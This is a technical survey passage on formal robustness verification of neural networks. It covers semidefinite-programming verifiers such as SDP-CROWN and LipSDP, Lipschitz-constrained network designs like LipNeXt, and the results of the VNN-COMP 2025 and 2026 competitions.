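Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on the first 200 test images for each of nine networks, using one V100 GPU. The table gives verified accuracy under ℓ2 changes to the input. The branch-and-bound column shows the best result among β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which had 300 seconds for branch and bound. The last column uses only the product of the layers' stretch factors, which is an upper bound on how much the network can magnify a change to its input.

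| Network and radius | Neurons | PGD upper bound | SDP-CROWN | Best branch and bound | α-CROWN | Product of stretch factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 994 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 41% | 1.5% | 29% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, 0.3 | 5,598 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 19.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge, 0.3 | 48,858 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, 24/255 | 9,326 | 55.5% | 49% (12 s) | 20% | 7.5% | 39% |
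| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 24/255 | 15,876 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 5,650 | 47% | 42.5% (10 s) | 36% | 24.5% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, 24/255 | 7,934 | 52.5% | 43.5% (9 s) | 18% | 6% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep, 24/255 | 9,838 | 50.5% | 46% (25 s) | 31.5% | 22.5% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 65,546 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 6% | 2.5% | 47.5% |

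The CIFAR-10 version of ConvLarge has 62,464 ReLUs, excluding the 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs that are part of its neuron count. That is far too many for earlier SDP methods, but SDP-CROWN verified 88% of the images that survived the attack.

Better optimization of the linear bounds would not have closed the gap. Chiu and colleagues also computed the best bounds the triangle relaxation can give, and these verified only 9% of the images on the fully connected network and 10% on the MNIST version of ConvSmall.

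The SDP-CROWN paper describes the method's tightness as approaching that of full SDP methods. A full SDP could run only on the fully connected network, where it reached 53%, well above SDP-CROWN's 32.5%, but took far longer. Even branch and bound with ordinary linear bounds did better than SDP-CROWN on this network.

The perturbations on CIFAR-10 are also small. An ℓ2 radius of 8/255 allows one color value to change by 8 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values to change by about a seventh of a step each.

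### How much depends on the training

Chiu and colleagues retrained all nine networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. They trained each network normally, then trained it again from scratch to imitate the first version's outputs, with a penalty on the magnification factors.

Such training makes a network easy to certify by much simpler methods. On the MNIST version of ConvLarge, the product of stretch factors alone verified 77%, and SDP-CROWN added only 2.5 percentage points, but it added 16 points on the CIFAR-10 version.

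In their 2026 work on affine-image propagation, Chiu and colleagues also ran SDP-CROWN on networks with ordinary or adversarial training. Two architectures appear both with and without the Lipschitz penalty, which allows a fairly direct comparison, although the radii differ:

| Network and training | Product of stretch factors | Accuracy | Radius | PGD upper bound | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
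| MNIST, Lipschitz penalty | 1.14 | 87.5% | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 1,132 | 98.5% | 0.15 | 98% | 42% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 514 | 98.5% | 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz penalty | 0.99 | 62% | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 325 | 80.5% | 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 632 | 70.5% | 32/255 | 63.5% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial at a larger radius | 446 | 60.5% | 32/255 | 53% | 14.5% |

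For networks trained without the penalty, SDP-CROWN verified fewer than half of the images that survived the attack, even with the extension that adds the neuron ranges. It verified nearly all such images for networks trained with the penalty, but those networks were 11 to 18.5 percentage points less accurate than the ones trained without it.

### Freeing the slopes

The 2026 version also drops α-CROWN's slopes, which suit the box rather than the ball. In the example with the disc around (0.5, 0.5), α-CROWN's line has a slope of 0.75 for each ReLU. Using a slope of 0.707 with λ = 0.414 instead raises SDP-CROWN's bound from −2.436 to the exact minimum of −2.414.

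Chiu and colleagues kept the original balls for the networks with a Lipschitz penalty, so those networks show the effect of this change alone. Verified accuracy rose by 2 to 11.5 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 version of ConvLarge, it reached 66.5%. Adding branch and bound raised it to 70.5%, just below the 72.5% upper bound, at 14 seconds per image. The original SDP-CROWN took 39 seconds on the same newer GPUs.

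The tilted ellipses of affine-image propagation also help on networks without the penalty. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, the two changes together raised verified accuracy from 33% to 90.5%. The largest network tested without the penalty has about 9,300 neurons, compared with about 65,000 in ConvLarge, so the results at that larger size still depend on the penalty.

The new version also verified 49.5% of the images on the small fully connected network, which closes most of the gap to the full SDP. The exact size of that gap is now uncertain because the 2025 paper reports 53% for the full SDP, while the 2026 attack failed on only 50.5% of the images, and no sound verifier can certify more than that. The network and radius are supposed to be the same, so either some detail of the experiments differs or one of the two figures is wrong.

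### Selected semidefinite constraints for ℓ∞ balls

A ball fits ℓ∞ changes poorly. The smallest ball around an ℓ∞ box has a radius √n times the box's half-width, so SDP-CROWN would overestimate the set of possible changes, as box-based methods do for ℓ2 balls. The theory of affine-image propagation also covers ℓ∞ boxes, but Chiu and colleagues tested it only on ℓ2 balls.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, take a different route for ℓ∞. They start from the triangle relaxation and add matrix entries for a few products of neuron values, at most 32 per hidden layer in the main experiments. They favor unstable neurons that have wide ranges and a strong influence on the margin. For each selected product $xz$, they require

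$$\begin{bmatrix} P[x^2] & P[xz] \\ P[xz] & P[z^2] \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

which means that the square of $P[xz]$ cannot exceed $P[x^2]\,P[z^2]$. They also multiply the bounds on $x$ and $z$ together, as Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio did. Constraints on 2 × 2 matrices lead to a second-order cone program, a type of problem between linear and semidefinite programming in difficulty.

On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, at a radius of 0.1, this relaxation verified 52% of the images, compared with 12% for the linear relaxation and 86% for the full SDP. The PGD upper bound was 90%. The relaxation took 0.31 minutes per image, and the full SDP took 329. This thousandfold difference probably overstates the gain, since Raghunathan and colleagues needed only about 25 minutes per image for networks of the same size in 2018, which is about 80 times as long as the new relaxation took.

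Maleki and colleagues also compared it with α,β-CROWN on small convolutional networks that had gone through certified training. Verified accuracy differed by less than 3 percentage points wherever both programs finished. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on two MNIST networks at a radius larger than the one used in training, but it ran on an old graphics card with 12 GB of memory.

### Using the SDP only where it is needed

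A fast verifier and an SDP can also work in sequence. A proof from any sound verifier is enough, so the SDP only has to handle the cases that faster methods fail to verify. In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026), a linear relaxation followed by an SDP verified 36% of the images in 72 minutes, while the SDP alone verified 22% in 156 minutes. The SDP alone should have verified at least as many images as the combination, but the solver often failed to converge.

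In their work on second-order cone relaxations, Maleki and colleagues apply the same idea to each rival class separately. They try the linear relaxation first, then the second-order cone program, and finally the SDP. If the SDP fails for one class, they stop, because the image can no longer be certified. On the network with 500 hidden neurons, this sequence verified the same 86% of images as the SDP alone and cut the average time from 329 to 71 minutes. Adding the SDP's constraints in stages, and leaving out those with little effect, reduced the average to 45 minutes. The first two stages take well under a minute, so almost all of the remaining time is spent on the SDP. On networks too large for the SDP, the sequence cannot match the SDP's accuracy.

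## Can semidefinite programs certify a network through its Lipschitz constant?

All the verifiers described so far need a new computation for each image. A bound on the network's Lipschitz constant needs to be computed only once, and certifying any image then requires only running the network on it. LipSDP, from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, computes such a bound with an SDP.

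### From a constant to a radius

If the Lipschitz constant is at most $L$, an input change of Euclidean length $r$ moves the vector of scores by at most $Lr$. The lead of class $y$ over class $j$ shrinks fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, so it can shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$. The prediction therefore cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

$$r = \frac{\min_{j \ne y}\,\big(f_y(\hat x) - f_j(\hat x)\big)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

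If the correct class leads by 3 and $L$ is 5, the certified radius is $3/(5\sqrt2)$, or about 0.42. Halving the bound on $L$ doubles every certified radius. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves the radius the same, because the lead and the constant both grow tenfold. One can also bound the Lipschitz constant of each lead directly, which is often tighter than using $\sqrt2\,L$ but takes 45 computations for ten classes, one per pair.

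Certifying the MNIST test set through the network's Lipschitz constant takes one SDP and 10,000 runs of the network, whereas the 2018 SDP would take almost half a year.

### Why multiplying the layers overestimates

Computing the exact constant is NP-hard. The simplest upper bound multiplies the stretch factors of the weight matrices, and a network with one input shows how this goes wrong:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

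The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product bound gives 2. The first layer turns a change $d$ into the pair $(d, -d)$, which is √2 times as long, and the last layer adds two numbers, which can stretch a change by another factor of √2. For the output to change by $2d$, the ReLUs would have to turn $(d, -d)$ into $(d, d)$, but they cannot flip a sign because a ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. The product bound uses only the fact that a ReLU never lengthens a change, which would still hold if the slope could be −1.

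LipSDP adds the missing information. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes in the two ReLU outputs. The slope limits say that $a(d-a)$ and $b(-d-b)$ are never negative, and

$$(a+b)^2 - d^2 + 2a(d-a) + 2b(-d-b) = -(a-b-d)^2.$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so $(a+b)^2 \le d^2$, which proves that the constant is at most 1. For any network with one hidden layer and weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ and a diagonal matrix $T$ of nonnegative multipliers such that

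$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W_1^\top T \\ T W_1 & -2T + W_2^\top W_2 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

The Lipschitz constant is then at most √ρ. Each further layer adds a block to the matrix. LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron and LipSDP-Layer one per layer. (A third version, with multipliers for pairs of neurons, is the one that Pauli and colleagues showed to be unsound.)

The inequality contains the weights but not the biases, and it allows each neuron to have any slope from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The resulting bound can be loose. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but LipSDP returns 2 because it allows both neurons to be active at once.

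For this reason, the LipSDP paper goes too far in treating the stretch factor of all the weight matrices multiplied together as a lower bound on the true constant. That number is the constant the network would have if every neuron were active, and in the last example it is 2, twice the true value. LipSDP's bounds came close to this number on trained MNIST networks, which shows that they were nearly as low as constraints of this kind allow but doesn't show that they were nearly exact.

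### Splitting the problem by layers

LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes on a 9-core computer for a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons. It took the same time for a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each (50,000 in total), because the researchers cut that network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. Each cut brings back some of the looseness that comes from multiplying bounds. Sulehman and Mu (2024) point out in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* that cutting also doesn't help with wide layers.

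Chordal decomposition avoids the loss at the cuts. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applies it to LipSDP. As with DeepSDP, it helps most in deep networks. The method can also add multipliers for pairs of neurons, but it is sound only without them.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, went further and handled one layer at a time. LipSDP's matrix has nonzero blocks only for neighboring layers, so block elimination reduces it to a recursion. With suitably scaled multipliers $\Lambda_i$, it starts from $M_0 = I$ and continues with

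$$M_i = \Lambda_i - \tfrac14\,\Lambda_i W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top \Lambda_i.$$

If every $M_i$ is positive definite, the squared Lipschitz bound is the largest eigenvalue of $W_\ell M_{\ell-1}^{-1}W_\ell^\top$, where $W_\ell$ is the last layer's weight matrix. This step is exact for any given multipliers $\Lambda_i$, and the approximation comes from choosing them one layer at a time. ECLipsE chooses each $\Lambda_i$ with a small SDP that includes the next layer's weights but no later ones. ECLipsE-Fast uses a formula that leaves out the next layer's weights too. For the network that computes $|x|$, ECLipsE finds the exact constant of 1, ECLipsE-Fast gives 1.41, and the product of the layers' spectral norms gives 2.

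For $n$ layers of $m$ neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate a running time proportional to $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP, $nm^4$ for ECLipsE and $nm^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. The table shows their results on random 50-layer networks, computed on a laptop. Each bound is given as a fraction of the product bound, so lower is better.

| Neurons per layer | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.379 (83 s) | 0.382 (17 s) | 0.621 (0.006 s) |
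| 40 | 0.525 (499 s) | 0.527 (28 s) | 0.735 (0.04 s) |
| 100 | over 15 minutes | 0.716 (102 s) | 0.851 (0.1 s) |
| 200 | 0.785 (1,378 s, in pieces) | 0.774 (1,387 s) | 0.884 (0.6 s) |
| 1,000 | no result | no result | 0.912 (16 s) |

ECLipsE is almost as tight as LipSDP but ran out of time at a width of 300. ECLipsE-Fast handled 50,000 neurons in 16 seconds, but its bound was only 9% below the product, which makes each certified radius about 10% larger.

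Xu and Sivaranjani also report that an older method, CPLip, gave the tightest bounds on small networks. Its bounds are almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's on all 18 networks where it finished, which suggests a missing factor of two. In the 2019 experiments, by contrast, CPLip's bounds were looser than LipSDP-Neuron's.

### A first-order solver for wider networks

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, followed the approach that Dathathri and colleagues had used for single images. Their program, LipDiff, replaces the matrix constraint with a penalty in the objective, proportional to the matrix's largest eigenvalue whenever that is positive. The penalty has to be large enough that violating the constraint never improves the objective. To find a sufficient size, they added limits on how much each neuron's output can change that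 leave the optimum unchanged. They also derived a starting point that reproduces the product bound exactly, so the search can stop at any time with a bound at least as good.

The table gives their bounds for the score of a single class:

| Network | Rows in the matrix | Product | LipSDP | LipDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 128 | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 (55 s) | 4.90 (29 s) |
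| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 (179 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 (2,777 s) |

LipSDP ran out of memory on a matrix with 4,021 rows, using a server with 528 GB. LipDiff needed 60 GB for the CIFAR-10 network, and its memory use grew roughly with the number of entries in the matrix, so ten times as many rows would take about 6 terabytes. Computing a bound for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, again required splitting the network into pieces, and the resulting bound was 73% below the product bound.

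On deep random networks, Xu and Sivaranjani got LipDiff bounds that were looser than the product, in one case more than two million times looser. The special starting point should prevent this, so those runs probably used a different one or had numerical errors. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the LipSDP family as much less scalable than the product.

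### One constant for every input

A global Lipschitz constant must bound the steepest change anywhere in the input space. Suppose the correct class leads by 3, and the lead changes by at most 1 per unit of distance near the image but by 10 somewhere far away. The global constant then certifies a radius of 0.3, although the prediction may be safe up to a radius of 3.

For ordinarily trained networks, this usually makes the certificate useless. The MNIST network that Chiu and colleagues trained without a Lipschitz penalty has a product bound of 1,132, so even a lead of 10 gives a radius of only 0.006. If an SDP lowered the bound tenfold, the radius would still be only 0.06, whereas their bound propagation verified most images at 0.15.

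One remedy is a local constant, which only has to hold in a ball around the image. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) finds the range of each neuron's input within the ball and uses it to narrow the limits on that neuron's slope. A stable ReLU then has a fixed slope of 0 or 1. As the ball shrinks, fewer neurons remain unstable, and the bound approaches the stretch factor of the network's derivative at the center. For a ball of radius 1 and random networks with five inputs and at most 60 neurons per layer, the most accurate version gave bounds about as tight as LipSDP-Neuron's or tighter, and it scaled much better with depth. But like other per-input verifiers, the method needs a new computation for every image and certifies nothing outside the ball.

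### Layers that satisfy the inequality by construction

The other remedy is to build networks whose constant is small from the start. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, used the LipSDP inequality for this. Their layer is

$$g(x) = x - 2\,W T^{-1}\max(0,\; W^\top x + b),$$

where $T$ is a diagonal matrix such that $T - W^\top W$ is PSD. To see why its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, let $d$ be a change in the input, $h = W^\top d$ the change entering the ReLUs and $s$ the change leaving them. Then

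$$\|d - 2WT^{-1}s\|^2 \;\le\; \|d\|^2 - 4\sum_i \frac{s_i(h_i - s_i)}{T_{ii}} \;\le\; \|d\|^2.$$

The first step uses the condition on $T$, and the second uses the ReLU's slope limits. Setting each diagonal entry of $T$ to the sum of the absolute values in the same row of $W^\top W$ gives a valid $T$ for any $W$, so nobody has to solve an SDP. Araujo and colleagues add adjustable positive weights to these sums and call the result an SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL). They also show that several earlier designs, including layers with orthogonal matrices, correspond to other choices of $T$. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) extends the construction to blocks with several inner layers.

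A chain of such layers also has a constant of at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of these designs, emphasizes that a certificate then requires one run of the network. The number of neurons, which limits every other method discussed so far, hardly matters.

### How large these networks have become

The largest such networks so far, with up to 2 billion parameters, come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Instead of SLL layers, LipNeXt combines orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every change, with absolute values and shifts that move features to neighboring positions in the image. Earlier designs computed each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters, which was slow. LipNeXt updates the matrices directly with small rotations and corrects the accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the training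 data.

The table shows verified accuracy for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. "Extra images" means that training also used images from a generative model.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
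| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet (2025), extra images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The CIFAR-10 results are far above those of SDP-CROWN, which verified at most 49.5% of images at the smaller radius of 24/255, though on much smaller networks. Increasing network size has helped less on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues report a gain of 3 percentage points over earlier work, but their network leads BRONet trained with extra images by only half a point, despite having 23 times as many parameters. A separately trained LipNeXt classified 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and verified 22.4% at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% verified by an older design at that radius.

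The choice of layer seems to matter less than the rest of the design. One comparison tested seven ways to control the Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10, all with extra images. Verified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, and SLL reached 76.8%.

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers of LipNeXt's size classify well over 80% of images correctly, so the constraint substantially lowers accuracy. *LiST* (2026) attributes this to lost expressivity, since a network whose scores can change only slowly cannot easily produce the large leads that a certificate needs. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the best current methods for ℓ2 changes.

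### The price of ℓ∞ changes

An ℓ2 certificate for $n$ input values shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$ when converted to ℓ∞, because the ℓ2 ball must contain the corners of the ℓ∞ ball. In the earlier one-neuron network, the lead of $1.5 + x_1 - \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1, which certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. That radius is exact. The certified ℓ∞ radius is only $1.5/\sqrt 2 \approx 1.06$, while the true one is 1.5.

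For CIFAR-10 the factor is 55. The largest LipNeXt network for that dataset verified 55.8% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which covers ℓ∞ changes of 1.95/255. That is better than the 47.8% that Dathathri and colleagues verified at 2/255 with a full SDP, though they used a much smaller network and no extra training images. But covering ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, another common test, would require an ℓ2 radius of 443/255. For 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet images the factor is 388, so even a certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers ℓ∞ changes of only two thirds of a brightness step.

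Bounding the constant for ℓ∞ changes directly would avoid the conversion, but this constant tends to grow with the size of the image. An ℓ∞ change can alter every pixel at once, so the constant sums the network's sensitivity to all of them.

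## Which verifiers do best on the same problems?

Papers on verification usually use their own networks, images and time limits, so their results are hard to compare. The yearly competition VNN-COMP gives every entrant the same problems. α,β-CROWN won the July 2026 edition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, or 94%, with a proof or a counterexample. A new program called Vibecheck settled 3,108. None of the thirteen entrants describes using semidefinite programming.

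### How the competition works

The organizers run every program on rented cloud machines. Each team picks one of three machines that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have fewer processors and a GPU. In 2026, ten of the thirteen programs ran on the same GPU machine. Networks and specifications come in two common file formats, ONNX and VNN-LIB. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025, teams had to finalize their programs' parameters before the organizers published the final problems. Teams can still choose different settings for each kind of problem, and many do.

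A benchmark is a set of related problems, such as 100 images for one classifier. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which should add up to at most six hours. In the main track of 2026, the average limit was 141 seconds per problem, and finishing early earned no extra points. The organizers score each program on a benchmark as a percentage of the best program's points, so a benchmark with 18 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. The main track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and the others go into an extended track.

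If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that breaks the specification. A verifier therefore loses points for a false proof only if another verifier finds such an input.

### The results of 2026 and 2025

The table shows scores in the main track, which had 24 benchmarks in 2026 and 16 in 2025, so the maximum scores were 2,400 and 1,600. Several programs use star sets, which are zonotopes whose shared unknowns must also satisfy linear inequalities.

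| Program | Main methods | Score 2026 | Problems settled | Wrong answers | Score 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation, branch and bound | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1 | 1,567 |
| Vibecheck | bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, branch and bound | 2,279 | 3,108 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,814 | 2,679 | 0 | 1,228 |
| NeuralSAT | logic solving with fast bounds | 1,726 | 2,637 | 94 | 1,430 |
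| NNV | star sets | 1,150 | 1,991 | 0 | 796 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting | 1,056 | 1,776 | 1 | 987 |
| Bright | bound propagation, branch and bound | 1,001 | 2,048 | 0 | – |
| n2v | star sets, zonotopes | 985 | 1,677 | 0 | – |
| SuperSimple | PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN | 665 | 1,551 | 14 | – |
| ACT | abstract interpretation, branch and bound | 650 | 1,558 | 10 | – |
| nnenum | star sets | 489 | 1,378 | 58 | 740 |
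| SobolBox | sampling, without sound proofs | 451 | 559 | 2 | 593 |
| Agate | interval bounds, input splitting | 0 | 254 | 955 | – |

Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Agate gave many wrong answers, largely because of a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

NeuralSAT lost third place to PyRAT because of the penalty for wrong answers. On a benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification problems, NeuralSAT settled 963 correctly but gave 86 wrong answers. The penalty made its score on that benchmark negative, which counts as zero. Without it, NeuralSAT would have earned about 89 points on the benchmark and finished one point ahead of PyRAT overall.

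ACT had the top score on a benchmark of small vision transformers, reporting proofs for all 200 problems. α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT's result needs independent confirmation because the benchmark's designers had removed almost all problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. Excluding ACT's result would raise the other programs' scores on this benchmark without changing the order of the top two.

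The α,β-CROWN team had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, but its program won because of its results on the other 17. The two leading programs scored about the same on the team's seven. The choice of benchmarks mattered more for lower-ranked programs. PyRAT earned 84% of the possible points on the other 17 but only 54% on the α,β-CROWN team's seven.

In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew. The extended track had nine more benchmarks. In that year's official scores, the organizers credited NNV with proofs for 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 problems and α,β-CROWN with counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 problems counted as both proved and disproved. Because of rounding, some counterexamples broke the specification on one machine but not on another. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as errors, and α,β-CROWN had the top score on all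 16 benchmarks. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another program's proof only if it breaks the specification in the organizers' own test without any tolerance.

### Which problems are still hard?

The largest network in both years was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems each time. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, which makes them much easier than you would expect for a network this large. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved all 32 of its problems in 2026.

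Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. One new benchmark uses seven-layer convolutional classifiers that went through certified training. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 problems, with an average time limit of six minutes each, and Vibecheck solved 33. The benchmark is difficult by design, since it includes 18 problems that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only program to solve any problems on two benchmarks. One concerns the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor, and α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems. In 2026, Vibecheck also solved all 80, while no other program proved any. The second benchmark consists of traffic sign classifiers whose activations are all +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of 45 problems in 2025 and 36 of 45 in 2026, but no program proved any of these classifiers robust in either year.

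Verifiers solved at least one problem in every benchmark in both editions. Progress since 2025 looks uneven, although the problems may not be identical from year to year. The number of problems α,β-CROWN solved rose from 129 to 160 of 200 on CIFAR-100 and from 175 to 177 on Tiny-ImageNet, but fell from 125 to 123 on the vision transformers.

### Why does no entrant use semidefinite programming?

The verifiers' own descriptions for 2025 and 2026 do not mention semidefinite programming. A verifier could use an SDP that its description omits, but even α,β-CROWN's detailed list of components does not include SDP-CROWN, which builds on the same kind of bound propagation.

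Time limits are one likely reason. LayerSDP took minutes per image even on small MNIST networks. One competition benchmark has networks with seven layers of 250 neurons and allows 30 seconds per problem on average. Time limits are harder to meet when there are many classes. With one SDP for each rival class, a CIFAR-100 problem would require solving up to 99 SDPs in 100 seconds, and a Tiny-ImageNet problem up to 199 in the same time.

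The shape of the input sets also favors bound propagation. The specifications mostly describe boxes, such as ℓ∞ balls. Every benchmark in the 2026 main track used the older version of VNN-LIB, which cannot express quadratic constraints on the inputs and therefore excludes ℓ2 balls, the input sets SDP-CROWN was designed for. The newer VNN-LIB 2.0 allows nonlinear constraints, so future editions of the competition could include ℓ2 balls.

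An SDP verifier would also have trouble with the variety of networks. Besides ReLUs, the benchmarks contain max pooling, softmax, sigmoid and trigonometric functions, often in networks with many convolutional layers. Every benchmark counts equally, so a verifier that handles only small fully connected ReLU networks cannot rank high, even if it solves every problem on those networks.

An SDP bound cannot find counterexamples by itself, and 37% of the problems that α,β-CROWN settled had one. Adding an attack to find them would be simple, as shown by SuperSimple, a program from RWTH Aachen University that runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting. It settled 46% of the main track without a GPU, but it found 1,007 counterexamples and only 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,982 proofs. An SDP could in principle supply some of the missing proofs, but many involve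 networks far too large for it.

The results therefore show that SDPs are of little use under these conditions. But under ℓ2 perturbations, and without such tight time limits, Chiu and Zhang's low-rank SDP certified more images than α,β-CROWN on small networks.

### Do the verifiers complement one another?

Results on whole benchmarks give little sign that different programs solve different problems, which would allow several programs together to settle more than the best one alone. In 2026, α,β-CROWN had the best score, sometimes tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. ACT beat it on the vision transformers, though ACT's result is doubtful. Vibecheck beat it on Tiny-ImageNet, by settling one more problem, and on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, where α,β-CROWN settled more problems but fell behind because of a wrong answer.

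Verifiers with similar totals may have settled different problems. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 160 problems and Vibecheck settled 158. If Vibecheck settled any that α,β-CROWN did not, the two programs together would settle more than 160.

Lower-ranked programs can also match the leaders on suitable problems. nnenum came eleventh, but without a GPU it solved all 62 problems in a benchmark on predicting the wear of aircraft parts and all 60 in one on an aircraft taxiing controller. It was the fastest of the ranked programs on one ACAS Xu problem, taking 0.99 seconds against 2.37 for α,β-CROWN. On another ACAS Xu problem, nnenum took 77.5 seconds and PyRAT took 1.93. A user who doesn't know in advance which method suits a problem could therefore save time by running several in parallel.

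The leading programs already do something similar internally. Vibecheck can use bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets or a mixed-integer solver, and α,β-CROWN also uses a mixed-integer solver for some small networks. This may be why the other programs solve so few problems that the leaders don't. Such a program could also use an SDP on problems where the SDP's tighter bound is worth the extra time.

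### Small control networks

Networks that steer machines are often small enough for a full SDP. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, so the matrix $P$ would have 306 rows, which a general-purpose solver can handle. The quadrotor networks have 275 parameters, so their matrices would be even smaller.

The competition's best programs are already very fast on such networks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The first 45 problems appear to test the property about a distant, slow intruder, which took Reluplex hours per network to check in 2017. PyRAT proved each of the 45 in under 3 seconds, excluding startup time.

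A single tight bound is less useful for ACAS Xu than for images because ACAS Xu specifications cover much larger input sets, spanning whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds. Even an SDP bound may be too loose over such a large region, in which case the verifier has to split it. If each SDP took one second, the verifier could bound about a hundred pieces in 116 seconds, whereas β-CROWN can bound thousands per second on a GPU.

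VNN-COMP mostly tests a network's output at a single moment. A controller usually needs to be checked over time, because each output changes the state of the machine and the new state becomes the next input. ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for such closed-loop systems, has a category for neural controllers. In 2026, four tools, one fewer than in 2025, attempted 12 benchmarks in this category. Sasaki and colleagues describe the category as complementary to VNN-COMP and caution that the choice of benchmarks may favor some tools. The results are therefore better evidence of what each tool can handle than of which tool is best.

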